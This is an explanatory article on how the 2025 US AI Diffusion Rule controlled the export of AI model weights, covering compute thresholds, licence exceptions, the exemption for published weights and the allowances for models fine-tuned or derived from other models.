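# How the 2025 US AI Diffusion Rule Treated Model Weights Derived from Other Models

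## What did the January 2025 rule control?

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) was the first US regulation to put export controls on the weights of AI models. The bureau (BIS) is the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces US export controls on goods and know-how with both civilian and military uses. The framework tightened existing controls on the chips used to train AI. It also required a licence to send abroad the weights of a model trained with 10^26 or more mathematical operations, unless those weights were public. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the framework, and AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists it as defunct.

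Developers routinely make new models from old ones, so the drafters of the control on weights had to decide which new models took on the legal status of the old, a problem that controls on chips do not raise.

### How one model comes from another

An AI model is a program that turns an input into an output through many mathematical operations. Its weights are the numbers that determine how much the result of each operation counts. Before training, the weights are more or less arbitrary and the output is meaningless. During training, data pass through the model and an optimization algorithm gradually adjusts the weights to improve the output. For a language model, the data are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. BIS called the weights "parameters" and defined a parameter as any value that a model learns in training.

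Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta published in July 2024, has 405 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up about 810 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on a smaller body of data, such as legal documents or examples of good customer service. It usually takes a small fraction of the operations used to train the original. Quantization stores the same weights at lower precision. Going from sixteen bits per weight to four shrinks Llama from 810 gigabytes to about 200, usually with some loss of accuracy. Distillation trains a second model, the student, on the outputs of a first, the teacher. The student may be far smaller than the teacher and need not contain any of the teacher's weights. A model made in any of these ways is a derived model.

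### Exports, reexports and deemed exports

The framework amended the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. The EAR include the Commerce Control List, a long list of controlled items. *Classify your item*, a BIS guide for exporters, explains that each entry on the list has a five-character Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The new entry for model weights was ECCN 4E091. The 4 stands for the category of computers, and the last three digits identify the entry. The E matters most here because it classifies the weights as technology, rather than equipment (A) or software (D).

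The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* (EAR) defines an export as a shipment or transmission out of the United States in any manner. Uploading weights from the United States to a server in Dublin is therefore an export, as is carrying them out of the country on a drive. A reexport moves an item subject to the EAR from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer changes the item's user or use within one foreign country.

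A deemed export is the release of technology or source code to a foreign person on US soil. The law treats it as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If a laboratory in San Francisco releases controlled technology to an engineer who is an Indian citizen on a work visa, it has legally exported that technology to India. According to the *Deemed Exports FAQs* from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the provision does not apply to naturalized citizens or permanent residents of the United States. Because BIS classed model weights as technology, these provisions reached every AI laboratory with foreign staff, and the framework needed a deemed-export exemption.

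Under the same regulations, sending or storing unclassified technology abroad is not an export if the technology stays under end-to-end encryption of a sufficient standard, no third party has the means to decrypt it, and nobody intentionally stores it in a country under a US arms embargo. This exception would presumably have let a developer keep an encrypted backup of controlled weights in a foreign data centre, but not run the model there, because the weights have to be decrypted first.

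### The chip controls in outline

BIS extended its licence requirement for chips, which had applied to certain countries, to the whole world, with exceptions. Buyers based in the United States or 18 partner destinations (together, the listed countries) could generally import chips without a licence. The strict existing rules stayed in place for Macau and for Country Group D:5, the EAR's group of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China. Buyers elsewhere could receive small quantities without a licence, apply for licences up to a national ceiling, or seek advance approval as a "validated end user", a data-centre operator with a larger allowance and strict security duties. BIS measured quantities in "total processing performance", and the control covered any chip with a score of at least 4,800. The national ceiling for 2025 to 2027 was 790 million, equivalent to about 165,000 chips with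 the minimum score or far fewer of the fastest chips.

### ECCN 4E091 and the counting of operations

The new entry is headed "'Parameters' for an artificial intelligence model trained utilizing 10^26 or more 'operations.'" BIS counted the mathematical operations of pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a very large body of data, and those of any later training, such as fine-tuning. It did not count collecting and curating the training data. A developer therefore had to add up the operations across the model's whole history, and a closed model that finished pre-training just under the threshold could cross it during fine-tuning.

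The total had to cover every step of the training process, "regardless of the implementation and hardware limitations", so it depended on the mathematics of the model and not on how fast or how fully the chips ran. BIS counted an eight-bit multiplication the same as a sixteen-bit one, although it adjusts for numerical precision when it scores chips.

BIS illustrated the method with a simple single-layer network in which each of I input neurons connects to each of O output neurons.

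1. Each connection has one weight, and the example has no other learned values, so the number of weights is N = I × O.
2. In the forward pass, which computes the output, the layer multiplies each weight by an input and adds the product to a running sum. That makes N multiply-accumulate operations. Each consists of one multiplication and one addition, so the forward pass takes 2N operations.
3. The backward pass works out how to change the weights. It takes 2N multiply-accumulate operations, or 4N operations. It costs twice as much as the forward pass because it has to find how the error depends on each weight and also how it depends on each input, so that earlier layers can be corrected too.
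4. Each item of training data therefore takes 2N + 4N = 6N operations, and a data set of D items takes 6ND.

With three inputs and two outputs, N is 6. For each example, the forward pass takes 12 operations and the backward pass takes 24, so a thousand training examples take 36,000.

The same formula gives a good estimate for a large language model, with N as the number of weights and D as the number of training tokens. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

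6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations

That is 38 per cent of the threshold. To reach 10^26 with a model of the same size, Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens. (Llama would have stayed outside the control even then, because its weights are public.)

For a real model, 6ND is an approximation. It omits some of the computation that relates the tokens of a passage to one another, which grows with the length of the passage. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only some of the weights, so N has to be the number of weights each token uses, or the formula will overstate the total. It is less clear how to count reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many answers and learns from the grades they receive. Generating those answers takes additional forward passes, at about 2N operations per token. The definition covers "all steps" of later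 training, which seems to include this generation, but BIS did not mention it and the worked example does not clarify whether it counts.

### Why weights, and why compute

BIS was concerned about what the most capable models might make possible. In the preamble, the explanation that precedes the legal text, it cited an assessment by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence that AI models could support advanced military uses and powerful cyberattacks, lower the barriers for non-experts to develop weapons of mass destruction, and assist mass surveillance. BIS chose to control weights because they are the part of a model that an adversary cannot easily get in another way. Model architectures and supporting code are often public or open to reverse engineering, but they produce only nonsense without the weights. The weights of an advanced model come only from months of training on thousands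 of advanced chips, which were already under export control.

Developers build in safeguards so that a chatbot will refuse, for instance, to help design a biological weapon. Someone who has the model's weights can remove those safeguards more easily than someone who can only send it questions. Weights are also easy to copy, and BIS argued that a terrorist group that obtained them even once might keep the model's full capabilities permanently, and that stopping further copies would be difficult.

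This last point explains why the licence requirement applied worldwide. According to open-source reporting that BIS considered credible, Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries that the earlier rules did not cover. A control on weights limited to certain destinations would have been even easier to evade, because weights can be sent anywhere in an instant while chips have to be shipped. For the same reason, BIS extended its jurisdiction to weights that foreign developers trained abroad on US-controlled chips.

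To tell dangerous models from ordinary ones, BIS used the amount of computation in training as "a reasonable proxy" for performance. It cited research finding that a model's performance depends largely on the number of its parameters, the size of its data set and the computation used to train it. Researchers disagree about whether it is better to add parameters or data, but they broadly agree that, for a fixed architecture, more computation goes with better performance. Compute is also convenient to regulate because developers decide how many operations to use before training starts. A company could therefore know in advance whether its next model would need a licence, which would be impossible if the rule relied on tests of the finished model.

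The weak point is the phrase "for a fixed architecture", because architectures and training methods keep improving, and better ones get more capability out of the same number of operations. BIS acknowledged this elsewhere in the preamble, where it explained that closed models were ahead of published ones because proprietary algorithmic advances had let their developers get more advanced capabilities from the same computing resources. If so, two models with equal operation counts can differ a good deal in what they can do. BIS said only that better measures might become available and that it would consider them.

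The rule set its threshold at 10^26 operations partly for practical reasons. Models below that level were already stored on servers around the world and available from foreign developers, so controlling them would have achieved little. Government experts agreed that the next generation of models, at 10^26 operations, would significantly lower the barriers to dangerous activities. This was a forecast about models that had barely begun to appear, and the preamble includes no test results to support it.

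### Who needed a licence

Every export, reexport or in-country transfer of weights under ECCN 4E091 needed a licence, whatever the destination. How a transfer was treated then depended mainly on where the recipient, or its ultimate parent company, had its headquarters. The rule listed 18 partners. They were Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia, New Zealand and twelve European countries: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland. BIS chose them because their governments had taken measures against the diversion of advanced technology and because their companies were likely to use AI in ways that served shared interests. India, Israel, Poland, Singapore, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates were not on the list.

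| Headquarters of the recipient and its ultimate parent | Location of the recipient | Position for controlled weights |
|---|---|---|
| Listed country | Anywhere except Macau and Country Group D:5 | No licence needed under License Exception AIA, if storage meets the security conditions |
| Listed country | Macau or Country Group D:5 | Licence needed; the preamble and the legal text differ on the review policy |
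| Any other country | Anywhere, including a listed country | Licence needed; BIS presumes denial |

A French company could thus have received controlled weights at a data centre in Brazil without applying for a licence, while an Indian company could not have received them in Paris. "Presumption of denial" means that BIS refuses an application unless the applicant persuades it otherwise.

The preamble is an unreliable guide to how BIS would review license applications for controlled weights. In one passage, BIS wrote that it would apply a presumption of denial to every application involving these weights. In a later passage, it limited that presumption to destinations outside the listed countries and said it would apply a presumption of approval inside them. The legal text, in section 742.6(b)(14), instead applies the presumption of denial to end users with headquarters or an ultimate parent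 outside the listed countries, and it sets no presumption for anyone else. An application for a US company's own office in Shanghai would therefore face a presumption of denial under the later passage of the preamble, but no presumption under the legal text.

License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA) was the only license exception available for controlled weights. BIS said it allowed these exports because US developers might need to store their models abroad to serve foreign customers well. Chip exporters using the same exception had to obtain a signed certification from the buyer and, for large orders, file it with BIS. The legal text did not require this of weight exporters, but it did require the recipient to store the weights in a facility that met three paragraphs of the security guidelines for validated end users, whether or not the facility had that status.

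- Paragraph 14 covered the building and its systems. The data centre had to meet the US government's security standard for highly sensitive cloud services, with a yearly attestation by an accredited outside assessor. It also needed mechanisms against tampering, server areas without windows, and either a round-the-clock guard patrol or an intrusion-detection system with a 15-minute response time.
- Paragraph 15 dealt with the weights themselves. They had to sit on dedicated devices that held no other organization's data. The operator had to cap the rate at which information could leave through every interface that gave access to them, directly or indirectly. If the permitted rate was high enough for someone to extract the weights within six months, the operator could allow access only through a narrow, well-defined and thoroughly reviewed interface.
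- Paragraph 18 concerned people. Operators had to vet everyone with unescorted access, exclude anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of Macau or a D:5 country, and run a programme against insider threats.

The six-month test was demanding. Llama's weights fill 810 gigabytes, and an average flow of about 51 kilobytes a second would move the whole file in half a year. A busy paid service could easily send out more than that in ordinary answers.

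A separate exemption lifted the licence requirement for deemed exports and deemed reexports to permanent and regular employees of a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a listed country. The Bureau of Industry and Security counts anyone employed for at least a year as a permanent and regular employee. It also counts long-term contractors who work full-time and exclusively for the company, under its direction, and have signed a nondisclosure certification. The employee's nationality did not matter, so a Chinese citizen on the permanent staff of a US laboratory could have worked with controlled weights without a licence. A visiting Chinese researcher would have needed one, as would an Indian engineer at the California office of a Singaporean company. The exemption did not let employees take the weights abroad, because that would have been an ordinary export.

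Cloud companies had to watch for exports by their customers. A developer that rents computing power receives the weights when training ends, and if its parent company is in the Emirates, for example, it may well send them there. BIS therefore added a "red flag" to its compliance guidance. A provider that helped train a controlled model for a company with headquarters or a parent outside the listed countries should ask whether the customer meant to export the model, and then either apply for a licence or tell the customer to do so. A provider that failed to act risked liability for aiding a violation. In addition, validated end users could not train a controlled model outside the listed countries without permission from BIS.

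BIS placed no new limits on remote use of a model. An application programming interface (API) lets a customer's software send questions to a model and receive answers while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Customers anywhere could keep using even the most advanced models through an API, subject to other US laws that already applied to them. The guidelines for validated end users also did not restrict API access or the rental of computing power for running models, and BIS promised not to restrict them unless it imposed equivalent restrictions on computing resources in the United States. This followed from the reasons for controlling weights, because a developer can apply its safeguards to every question sent through an API and can cut a customer off. But the customer keeps the answers, which can be used to train another model.

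### The dates

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the framework as an interim final rule, which takes legal effect before the public has had a chance to comment. It took effect on 13 January 2025, a week before the change of administration, and appeared in the Federal Register on 15 January. Public comments were due by 15 May 2025, which was also the deadline for exporters to comply. *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, a BIS web page for exporters, explained that companies could use the new license exceptions at once if they were ready.

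The three paragraphs on security had a later compliance date, 15 January 2026. On a plain reading, a company could have sent controlled weights abroad under License Exception AIA without meeting the storage conditions for the first eight months of the licence requirement. The withdrawal came before both compliance dates, so no exporter ever had to comply with the licence requirement or the storage conditions.

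## Why were published weights exempt, and how did they free some closed models?

ECCN 4E091 covered only weights that developers kept private. Note 1 to the entry left out every model that was "published" under section 734.7(a) of the EAR. Note 2 also left out closed models trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best published model. Both notes used a definition of "published" that BIS had drafted with technical papers and software in mind.

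### What counts as published

According to *§ 734.7 Published* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, unclassified technology or software is published once it is "available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Examples include public libraries, open conferences, publicly accessible websites, and subscriptions that anyone may buy, whatever the price.

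A further example allows an author to send a manuscript, data set or algorithm to co-authors, journal editors or researchers doing fundamental research, if the author intends to make it public once accepted. A developer might have relied on this to share unreleased weights with outside academics, but the wording fits a paper under review much better than a product that hasn't launched.

Published technology falls outside the EAR altogether, so it needs neither a license nor a license exception. The Linux Foundation, which hosts many large open-source projects, explains in its guide *The EAR and Open Source Software* that this is why programmers can freely share most open-source code across borders. The guide adds that European Union rules similarly exclude technology "in the public domain", and that controlling published software would be a major shift in US policy.

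BIS adopted the present wording of the definition in a rule printed in the Federal Register (2016). BIS said the definition was substantially the same as those used by the four international export control groups the United States belongs to, including the Wassenaar Arrangement on conventional arms and dual-use goods. One commenter on the draft called internet posting a "loophole", since a website might be obscure and the rule did not specify how long the material had to stay up. Another warned of intentional abuse. BIS nonetheless confirmed that published technology is not subject to the EAR, even if it was before its release.

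Another commenter pointed out that the definition does not address information posted by someone other than its rightful owner. BIS agreed and said that other laws cover such cases. The gap is serious for model weights. In February 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to researchers it had approved, and about a week later someone posted the weights on a public forum. If the weights of a model under ECCN 4E091 had leaked in the same way, it would have been unclear whether they were still subject to the EAR.

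### The precedent of encryption software

For years, encryption software was the main exception to the principle. The US government treated it as a munition until 1996, when an executive order moved most of it to the Commerce Control List. Even then, it was not treated like other software. The Code of Federal Regulations (2001) states that its questions and answers on published technology do not apply to the encryption software transferred under that order.

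In the control entry for encryption software, BIS still explains that it controls such software "because of its functional capacity", not for any information it conveys. The EAR therefore covered encryption source code on a disk but not the same code printed in a book. In 1997 volunteers in Europe took advantage of this to rebuild PGP, an email encryption program, by scanning its printed source code.

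Two men challenged the controls as a restraint on free speech. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written as a graduate student. In 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit held that source code was speech and that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a new decision came. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs for his course on computers and the law. In 2000 the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but it sent the case back without deciding whether the controls were valid.

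The exception for encryption then shrank. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2011) stopped controlling publicly available encryption object code, the machine-readable form of a program, if the matching source code met certain conditions. It reasoned that no regulation prevented people from making such software public, and that anyone could download it once it was public. According to the Apache Software Foundation, which oversees many open-source projects, publicly available encryption source code was also exempted in September 2016, on the condition that BIS and the National Security Agency were told where to find it.

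This history supports the exemption for published weights more clearly on practical grounds than on constitutional ones. The 2011 reasoning applies almost word for word, since a licence requirement cannot keep a file from people who can already download it. The court cases are harder to apply because Bernstein and Junger had written source code, which programmers read. Nobody can read the 405 billion weights of Llama 3.1, which are much closer to object code, and the government could again argue that it was regulating what they do. But researchers do study weights and publish what they find, so a challenger could argue that the government was regulating expression.

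The definition also did not force BIS to exempt weights. Since 2020, section 734.7(c) has kept certain files for making firearms subject to the EAR, even when they are on the internet, if they are ready to load into a 3D printer or similar machine. BIS could have proposed a similar paragraph for the weights of powerful models, but it would then have had to defend it in court.

### Open weights under restrictive licences

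Many developers who release weights attach conditions. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies, describes open-weight licences as increasingly customized, with special terms on commercial use, redistribution, attribution and deployment. Many models still have simple licences. IntuitionLabs' *Open Weight AI Model Licenses* lists Mistral 3 and the largest Qwen3 models among those released under the standard Apache 2.0 or MIT licences, which let anyone use, change and pass on the weights. By contrast, Meta does not license its multimodal Llama 4 models to people domiciled in the European Union or companies with their principal place of business there, although they may use products that others have built with the models.

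Law firms explaining the diffusion framework to clients disagreed on how much license terms matter. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) advised that many open-weight models would be outside the control "depending on the terms of their license", but did not say which terms would disqualify a model. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* and Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* treated open-weight models as uncontrolled, with no condition about their licenses.

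Limits on use are the easier case because the definition concerns restrictions on "further dissemination". The licence for Llama 3.1, for example, forbids military applications and requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission. These terms mostly restrict how people use the weights, and recipients may still pass the weights on with a copy of the licence.

The old encryption rules give this reading some support. A former license exception for publicly available encryption source code, reproduced by the legal database Casemine, applied even if the developer charged a fee or royalty for commercial products made with the code. BIS evidently thought that code could be public and still carry commercial terms. The analogy is imperfect because code under that exception remained subject to the EAR, and because BIS had expressly allowed for fees there, while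 section 734.7 has no equivalent sentence.

A ban on redistribution is a harder case, because it looks like the kind of restriction that the definition of "published" rules out. But BIS explained in 2016 that the relevant restrictions do not include copyright protections. Otherwise, almost no modern book would count as published, since its buyers may not copy it. A developer could argue that a ban on redistribution only repeats what copyright already provides, and that anyone can still get the weights from the developer's own site. The argument is weaker if users must accept a contract before they download, because a contract can impose duties that copyright does not. It is also unsettled whether copyright protects model weights at all, since an algorithm sets their values.

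Most likely, weights that anyone could download counted as published, whatever the terms of use, and weights available only to approved applicants did not. The framework's preamble supports this reading. In it, BIS defined a closed-weight model as one whose weights are not published, called all other models "open-weight", and did not discuss licences. A strict reading would also have had strange results. If Meta's exclusion of Europeans made a future Llama model unpublished, an American company might have needed a licence to send a French customer a file that was on a public website.

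In January 2025 the answer did not directly affect any open model, since BIS knew of none above the threshold. It could have affected closed models indirectly, because Note 2 compares them with the most advanced *published* model. Disqualifying a leading open model because of its licence could therefore have left more closed models subject to export controls.

### Why BIS left published weights alone

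The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) exempted published weights partly because no open-weight model was known to have used more than 10^26 operations, so the exemption covered no known model that would otherwise have been controlled at the time. BIS and the other agencies involved also judged that the best open models were less powerful than the best closed ones, partly because closed developers had proprietary methods and open developers had used less computation.

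BIS then weighed the risks of open models against their benefits. Small independent groups could use the weights to study whether models are safe and trustworthy, and to work on defences against cyberattacks. Governments and outside researchers could examine the risks for themselves. Small companies could build products that need expertise the leading AI developers lack. BIS gave the example of translation software, where many of the best applications came from small firms using open-weight models. Only the developer, those who negotiated access with the developer or a deployer, and thieves could use a closed model's capabilities.

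BIS cited a July 2024 report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another Commerce Department agency. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had called for the report. NTIA concluded that there was not enough evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restrictions later. It recommended that the government collect evidence, evaluate it and be ready to act. BIS took the same position, writing that the benefits of open weights "currently" outweighed the risks and that the government would keep monitoring them.

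These reasons justify exempting the open models of January 2025, but they are a much weaker case for exempting an open model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the only kind ECCN 4E091 could have controlled. Government experts expected models of that size to significantly lower the barriers to dangerous activities, while BIS was weighing the benefits of weaker models. BIS could have set a time limit on the exemption, or a level of computation or capability at which it would end. It did neither, so the exemption would have covered far more powerful open models until BIS changed the regulations.

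### Publishing as a way out of the control

A developer could take its own closed model out of the control by publishing it. Suppose a US laboratory finishes a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations. It needs a licence to send the weights privately to a hospital group headquartered in India, and BIS presumes denial. If it posts the weights on a public website instead, anyone can download them without a licence, including the hospital group and military users in the arms-embargoed countries of Group D:5. Posting the weights needs no licence either, because BIS wrote in the preamble about letting developers publish open weights "without a license".

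BIS also protected this choice in its security guidelines for data centres. In AGORA's copy of the regulatory text, the guidelines end with an "Exemption for Intentional Publication", under which none of their provisions may be read to prevent "intentional publication of model weights, data, or code". Without it, a company could hardly publish controlled weights while obeying the guidelines' cap on how fast information could leave. The word "intentional" presumably means that a leak would still have been a breach.

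The exemption applied only if the developer published the weights to everyone. A laboratory that shared them only with fifty vetted universities, or with applicants it had checked, would have taken more care than one that posted them online, but its transfers would still have been exports of a controlled item. Full publication was legally the easiest course for a company that wanted to help foreign researchers and could not get licences.

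Publishing did not end all of a developer's duties, however. Centre Law Group's *Publication is not a Panacea* warns software companies that they can publish code properly and still violate other export control laws. For example, section 744.6 of the EAR requires US persons to have a licence for services that relate to missiles or to chemical or biological weapons in various countries, even if the technology they use is published. An engineer who helped a foreign weapons programme adapt a published model could have broken the law, even though the download was legal.

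The obvious objection to the exemption is that it defeats the control. BIS justified its presumption of denial partly by what could happen if a terrorist group obtained an advanced model's weights even once. Publishing the weights makes them available to every such group at once, and anyone who has them can remove the safeguards. It is hard to see why deliberately releasing weights to everyone should need no permission if a single theft is an extreme risk.

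One reason for the exemption is that nobody can recall published weights. Copies spread to other sites and private drives within hours, so a licence requirement imposed afterwards would burden law-abiding exporters without affecting the copies everyone else holds. This is a good reason not to control weights after publication, but it does not explain why developers should be free to publish them in the first place. For that, BIS relied on the benefits of openness. Requiring a licence to publish would also have been a prior restraint of the kind Bernstein challenged, though BIS did not give this as a reason.

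A better defence of the control rests on how companies behave. A developer that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model does not usually give it away, and BIS assessed that developers were holding their most advanced closed models closely. While they continued to do so, the control had a real purpose in stopping private transfers to risky recipients and making companies guard the weights they stored abroad. But this defence depends on commercial decisions that BIS did not control. A single company could have made the restrictions on comparable closed models pointless by publishing a leading model, perhaps to undercut its competitors.

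### Note 2 and the closed models it freed

BIS anticipated that last possibility in Note 2. If a powerful model is freely available, someone who wants an AI model for harmful purposes will download it and has no incentive to steal or smuggle a weaker closed one. Controlling the weaker model would reduce its developer's foreign business without protecting anyone. BIS also expected increasingly powerful models to be available from foreign sources, which would make controls on general-purpose models behind the frontier ineffective. Note 2 therefore applies wherever the best published model comes from, so a Chinese company could have loosened the control on American developers by releasing a sufficiently strong model.

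In the preamble, BIS described the exclusion as covering closed models "less powerful" than the most powerful open one, but the legal text bases the comparison on numbers of operations. Determining whether a closed model is excluded takes four steps.

1. Find the most advanced published model, judged by "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks", which are standard tests of a model's abilities.
2. Identify the most efficient published methods for training AI models.
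3. Estimate how many operations those methods would need to produce an equally capable model. This is the Note 2 figure.
4. Compare the figure with the operations used to train the closed model. If the closed model used fewer, ECCN 4E091 does not control it.

A closed model was controlled only if its training operations reached both the ordinary threshold of 10^26 and the Note 2 figure. Note 2 therefore freed no closed models while its figure stayed below 10^26. But if someone had published a model capable enough to raise the figure to 3 × 10^26, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would no longer have been controlled.

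| Operations used to train a closed model | Note 2 figure below 10^26 | Note 2 figure of 3 × 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 × 10^25 | Not controlled | Not controlled |
| 2 × 10^26 | Controlled | Not controlled |
| 3 × 10^26 | Controlled | Controlled, because it is not below the figure |
| 5 × 10^26 | Controlled | Controlled |

Published weights are outside the EAR, but a closed model freed by Note 2 would have been outside only ECCN 4E091. It would still have been subject to the EAR, probably as EAR99, the residual class for items that no entry on the control list covers. Exporters can send EAR99 items to most of the world without a licence, but they still need one for embargoed destinations, certain prohibited uses and many recipients on government blacklists.

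The Note 2 figure can be far lower than the number of operations that the developer of the best published model actually used. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. In December 2024, a few weeks before BIS issued the framework, the Chinese company DeepSeek published DeepSeek-V3, which did better than Llama on most of the benchmarks DeepSeek reported. Each token passes through about 37 billion of its weights, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

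6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

That is less than a tenth of Llama's total, and DeepSeek described its methods publicly. An official estimate in January 2025 might therefore have put the figure near 3 × 10^24, about 3 per cent of the ordinary threshold. ArentFox Schiff wrote that Note 2 allowed the scale to "float upwards" with published models. It would have risen only if open models improved so much that matching them took more operations even with the best published methods.

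Using operations made the test easier to apply, since a developer knows how many it has used, but it fits poorly with the reasoning behind the exclusion. BIS believed that closed developers had secret methods that got more capability out of the same computation. If a laboratory's private methods were twice as efficient as the best published ones, its closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would be as capable as one trained by published methods with 4 × 10^26. If the open model had used 3 × 10^26 operations, as in the earlier example, Note 2 would free the laboratory's model from control, although it would be stronger than anything the public could download and well worth stealing. A badly trained closed model with 3.5 × 10^26 operations would remain under control even if it were weaker than the open one.

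An aggregate benchmark score also hides differences between skills. A closed model trained mainly on biology might fall below the compute threshold and score lower overall than the best open model, yet be much better at the tasks that worried BIS. In the rule, BIS does not name the benchmarks or explain how to combine them.

The last sentence of the main text of Note 2 provides that, for the sake of certainty, the number of operations needed "should not decrease with algorithmic improvements". Suppose the figure is 3 × 10^26 and somebody publishes a training method that needs half as many operations, so matching the best open model now takes only 1.5 × 10^26. If the figure fell accordingly, the closed model with 2 × 10^26 operations would come back under control, perhaps after its developer had already installed it in data centres around the world. Note 2 keeps the figure at 3 × 10^26, so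 the developer can plan on it.

The drawback of this certainty was that a laboratory could use the new method to train, with 2.8 × 10^26 operations, a closed model that would have taken 5.6 × 10^26 before. The model would not be controlled, even though it would be far ahead of the best open model. Each further improvement in published methods would have widened the gap, until better open models raised the figure again. The figure also helped determine the Note 1 allowance, the additional training that a model derived from published weights could receive without becoming controlled. Keeping the figure high would therefore have helped the developers of those models as well.

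### Who was to work out the figure

In the preamble, BIS assigned the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy to determine which closed models were less powerful than the best open one. The institute was a Commerce Department body set up to test advanced models, and the Energy Department runs the national laboratories, which have supercomputers and nuclear weapons expertise. Under the legal text, exporters could classify their own models by relying on BIS guidance or on technical opinions from the institute and the Energy Department, "should such opinions have been published". They could also submit a classification request and have BIS decide.

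Exporters classify most goods themselves, usually by comparing a product's specifications with the control list. Under this rule, they would have had to rank the world's open models and estimate how much computation it would take to reproduce the best of them. ArentFox Schiff suggested that companies that found this difficult could ask BIS instead. On a strict reading, asking BIS was a company's only choice until official guidance appeared, because the text let it classify its own model only "by relying on" such guidance or opinions.

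BIS named a page on its website where it would post the guidance. It is not clear whether BIS, the institute or the department published a Note 2 figure before the framework was withdrawn in May 2025. No exporter had a use for such a figure when the framework came out, because the best open models had been trained with well under 10^26 operations.

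## When did a model built on published weights become controlled?

People who download a published model often want to train it further. A bank might fine-tune one on its own correspondence, or a software company on its own code, and neither is likely to publish the result. The fine-tuned version is then a new closed model, and its operation count includes all the training of the original. Without a special provision, a company that fine-tuned a published model of 1.2 × 10^26 operations for an afternoon would have needed a licence to export the result, even though anyone could download the original.

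In the second sentence of Note 1 to ECCN 4E091, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) let developers train published weights further, up to a limit, and keep the new weights private without those weights becoming controlled. BIS explained in the preamble that users of open-weight models may need to fine-tune them for beneficial purposes, and it called the permitted amount of additional training "relatively small".

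### The allowance in Note 1

Under the legal text, ECCN 4E091 does not control a model derived from published weights unless its additional training exceeds 2.5 × 10^25 operations or "25 percent of the training 'operations' defined in Note 2", whichever is higher.

BIS did not define "derived". Fine-tuning plainly counted, since BIS gave it as the reason for the provision. Quantization presumably counted too, and because it usually involves little or no training, it would have used little of the allowance. The provision applied in the same way no matter who did the work, so Meta could have published a model and kept its own improved version private on the same terms as a stranger who had downloaded it.

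Only "additional" operations count towards the limit. A developer therefore starts from zero at the published weights, however many operations went into making them. The method of counting is the same as for the heading of the entry. (Technical Note 3 can also add operations when another model generated the training data.)

The percentage applies to the Note 2 figure, the number of operations that the best published methods would need to match the most advanced published model. If F stands for that figure, the allowance is:

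A = max(2.5 × 10^25, 0.25 × F)

The two amounts are equal when F is 10^26, because a quarter of 10^26 is 2.5 × 10^25. Below that point, the fixed amount applies. In January 2025, F was probably near 3 × 10^24, and a quarter of that is 7.5 × 10^23, or 3 per cent of the fixed amount. The percentage would have mattered only once open models had improved enough to raise F above 10^26. If F had risen to 4 × 10^26, for example, the allowance would have been 10^26. A model lost the exemption only if it had received "more than" the limit, so one with exactly 2.5 × 10^25 additional operations would still have been exempt.

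The fixed amount was useful in practice because a developer that stayed within 2.5 × 10^25 operations did not have to work out F, or even know how many operations had gone into the model it was building on.

The compute allowance was small only in comparison with the threshold of 10^26 operations. It was more than seven times the total used to train DeepSeek-V3 and about two-thirds of what Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B, enough to train that model on another 10 trillion tokens.

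### Conflicting accounts of the limit

The preamble gives the fixed amount as 2 × 10^25 operations, but the legal text gives 2.5 × 10^25. The legal text prevails because it is the part that amends the Code of Federal Regulations. The higher number also makes more sense because it is exactly a quarter of the 10^26 threshold, so the fixed amount and the percentage are equal there. With the lower number, they would be equal at 8 × 10^25. BIS may have rounded the number in the preamble or left it over from an earlier draft. In July 2026, the online Federal Register record of the rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025) still listed no corrections. A company that had added 2.2 × 10^25 operations to a published model of 9 × 10^25 would have needed a licence under one number but not the other.

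Law firms explaining the rule to clients described the percentage test differently from the text and from one another. ArentFox Schiff put the threshold at 25 per cent of the operations used to train the most advanced open-weight model. This is close to the Note 2 figure but can be much higher if the developer trained its model inefficiently. Perkins Coie put it at 25 per cent of "the total training" operations. WilmerHale gave 10^25 operations or 10 per cent, which match neither the preamble nor the legal text.

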